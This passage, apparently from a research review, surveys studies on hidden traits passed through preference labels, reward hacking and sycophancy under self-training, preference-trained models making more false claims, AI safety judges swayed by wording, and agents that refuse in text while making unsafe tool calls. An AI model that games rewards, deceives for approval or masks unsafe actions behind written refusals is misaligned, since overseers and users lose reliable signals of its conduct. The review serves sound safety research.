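An AI labeller's choices can reflect traits unrelated to answer quality. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels alone can pass on such a trait. They had a student model, Qwen2.5-7B, continue number sequences in five ways. A second copy, the labeller, then calculated the probability of each continuation under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one telling it that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. The continuation whose probability rose most from the neutral instructions to the animal ones became the winner, and the one whose probability rose least became the loser.

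After DPO on these pairs, the student favoured cats more strongly in multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. When Magistrali and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every pair, its preference for cats fell below that of a control model. The text was the same in both cases, so the labels must have caused the difference. Labels for lions had a similar effect. In some cases, a second round of labelling and training strengthened the preference.

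The usual measures of data quality would not detect this problem. Neither sequence of numbers is better than the other, so there is no reference label from which to calculate a flip rate.

The experiment is still very different from normal labelling. The student and labeller were the same model, which earlier work suggests makes such transfer easier. Only three animals were tested, and the effect was weakest for pandas. The labels came from the labeller's internal probabilities, and Magistrali and colleagues made only a preliminary test of a labeller that states its choice in words. They describe each label as one bit, but choosing a winner and a loser from five continuations allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. Hidden traits can also be hard to pass on. When Africa and Mani (2026) tried a related method in which the student learns from text, fewer than a fifth of their 25 runs produced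 a measurable preference (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*).

Africa and Mani's main experiments concern a different question, whether a model's own answers can train away a fault. In one of them, they taught Llama-3.1-8B to cheat by exploiting flaws in how tasks are graded, which researchers call reward hacking. They then trained it further on answers that it had generated itself, and replaced some of these with answers from another model. The table shows the change in its rate of reward hacking:

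| Share of answers replaced | Replacements from an 8B model | Replacements from a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

The weaker model's answers suppressed the fault better than the stronger model's. Africa and Mani suggest this may be because answers from a similar model are closer to what the trained model would write.

This result calls for even more caution than the one about animals. The replacement answers, which Africa and Mani call labels, are texts for supervised fine-tuning, not marks on preference pairs. The experiment covers only one model and one fault. Nothing has been replaced in the 0% row, so its two figures should be equal, and the 5.4-point gap between them suggests how much chance matters. The paper describes the weaker source as an instruction-tuned model in one place and as a base model in another. It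 also gives a starting rate of 22.8%, which cannot fall by 39 percentage points, so the changes may be relative. At most, the experiment is a reason to judge a source of training data by the model trained on its data, as the *AIR* results on labellers also suggested.

### Do preferred answers mean honest and safe behaviour?

A win rate would be a useful guide to alignment if models that won more often were also more honest. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds. The models learned from the messages most of the audience preferred and from the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked the models' new messages for false claims.

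| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more popular with the simulated audience but less honest, despite instructions to stay truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

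However, win rate and honesty were only loosely related. Qwen made false claims in about four more sales pitches out of 1,024, although its win rate hardly changed. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also used neither DPO nor noisy labels. Their results still show that a higher win rate can accompany less honesty, so experimenters have to measure honesty separately.

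Preference training can also protect a model from becoming more sycophantic. Africa and Mani applied their self-training methods to models that had been trained to agree with wrong answers. This sycophancy grew by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but not in the instruction-tuned version, which had already been through preference training. However, when they used a public reward model to choose the training answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose slightly on average, by 1.5 points.

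#### Safety scores

Measuring safety separately requires a judge that responds to the harm in an answer and not to its style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording can sway AI judges, sometimes by more than the difference between the models they are comparing. Most judges were robust to changes in length. A judge's agreement with people poorly predicted how well it resisted such surface features, so checking agreement, as is usual, can miss this weakness.

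In *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding one sentence to the answers without changing their content reversed 8 to 20% of some judges' safety verdicts. One deployed safety filter changed none of its verdicts, while another changed 12%. The paper recommends restyling the answers, scoring them again and reporting how many verdicts change. In a comparison of training methods, this would show whether a method's safety advantage is larger than the effect of its tone.

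#### From answers to actions

Most preference benchmarks test only written answers, but language models increasingly work as agents that use tools to search, send messages or change records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined whether refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They gave five models the same harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as a bank transfer without the required approval.

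| Model | Parameters | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refusals followed by an unsafe call when tools were available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 44% | 29% |
| Command R 7B | 7 billion | 67% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 75% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 63% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 76% | 23% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so they would look about equally safe on chat scores alone, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because, although it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, every one of those calls was unsafe. Explicit safety instructions reduced the problem in all five models without eliminating it.

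The prompts with tools also name the tools and ask the model to use them, so the comparison changes more than whether tools are available. But other papers found similar results. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more violations with tools, even for identical prompts that the models refused in text, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) also found that refusals in text and tool calls diverge. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so a judge who read only the text would have marked those turns as safe.

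In a pilot described in *Before Retrieval Begins*, training on written refusals, without any tool calls, also reduced harmful tool calls in some models. The pilot used a single seed, and the same recipe didn't work cleanly for every model. According to *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut found that safety training in agents persists when developers later train them to be more helpful, but that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differs from the one in chat.

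Later training can also undo part of the effect. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to use a search engine. In one test condition, this lowered the safety of the models' search queries by up to 68.6%. Yang and colleagues restored the original level with harmless training data, without a loss of accuracy. A preference benchmark run before such training may therefore not reflect how the model behaves when people use it.

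### From small models to frontier training

The four newest comparisons of noise-tolerant methods used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of the most capable models would need to know whether the ranking of methods stays the same as models grow, and Li's experiments give a reason to doubt that it does. SimPO ranked last at 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, was still behind SFT, KTO and DPO at 3 billion, and ranked first at 7 billion.

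The change could have occurred because only added weights were trained in the largest model. But SimPO scored 6.9% at 3 billion parameters with both this technique and full training, so model size is the likelier cause. Without a full training run at 7 billion parameters, the experiment can't rule out a combination of the two. Li also used only one family of models and added no label noise.

The choice of method also mattered much less on tasks other than the one used for training. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K problems with five different methods, differed by up to 19.3 points on the GSM8K test. They differed by only 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems and 0.47 points on three general reasoning tests. These tests measure ability, not alignment, but the results show that a large lead on prompts like those in the training data can nearly disappear on other prompts.

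Africa and Mani found that model size can reverse the effect of a training method. Training on self-generated answers reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but at 70 billion it increased reward hacking in all 10 runs, by an average of 23 points. The same training worked better in the larger models against the broad misbehaviour that emerges after training on narrow bad examples, succeeding in all 10 runs. The large-model runs used only one seed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but extrapolating from the small models would have given the wrong direction for reward hacking.

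Commercial training also combines more feedback signals than these benchmarks do. OpenAI says it trains its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning on many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects the result. A loss that handles flipped labels well when preference labels are the only feedback may therefore make little difference in such a mixture, or interact badly with another signal. To find out, a developer would have to compare the methods at several model sizes, then repeat the comparison within the full training process and test the final model's honesty and tool use as well as its win rate.
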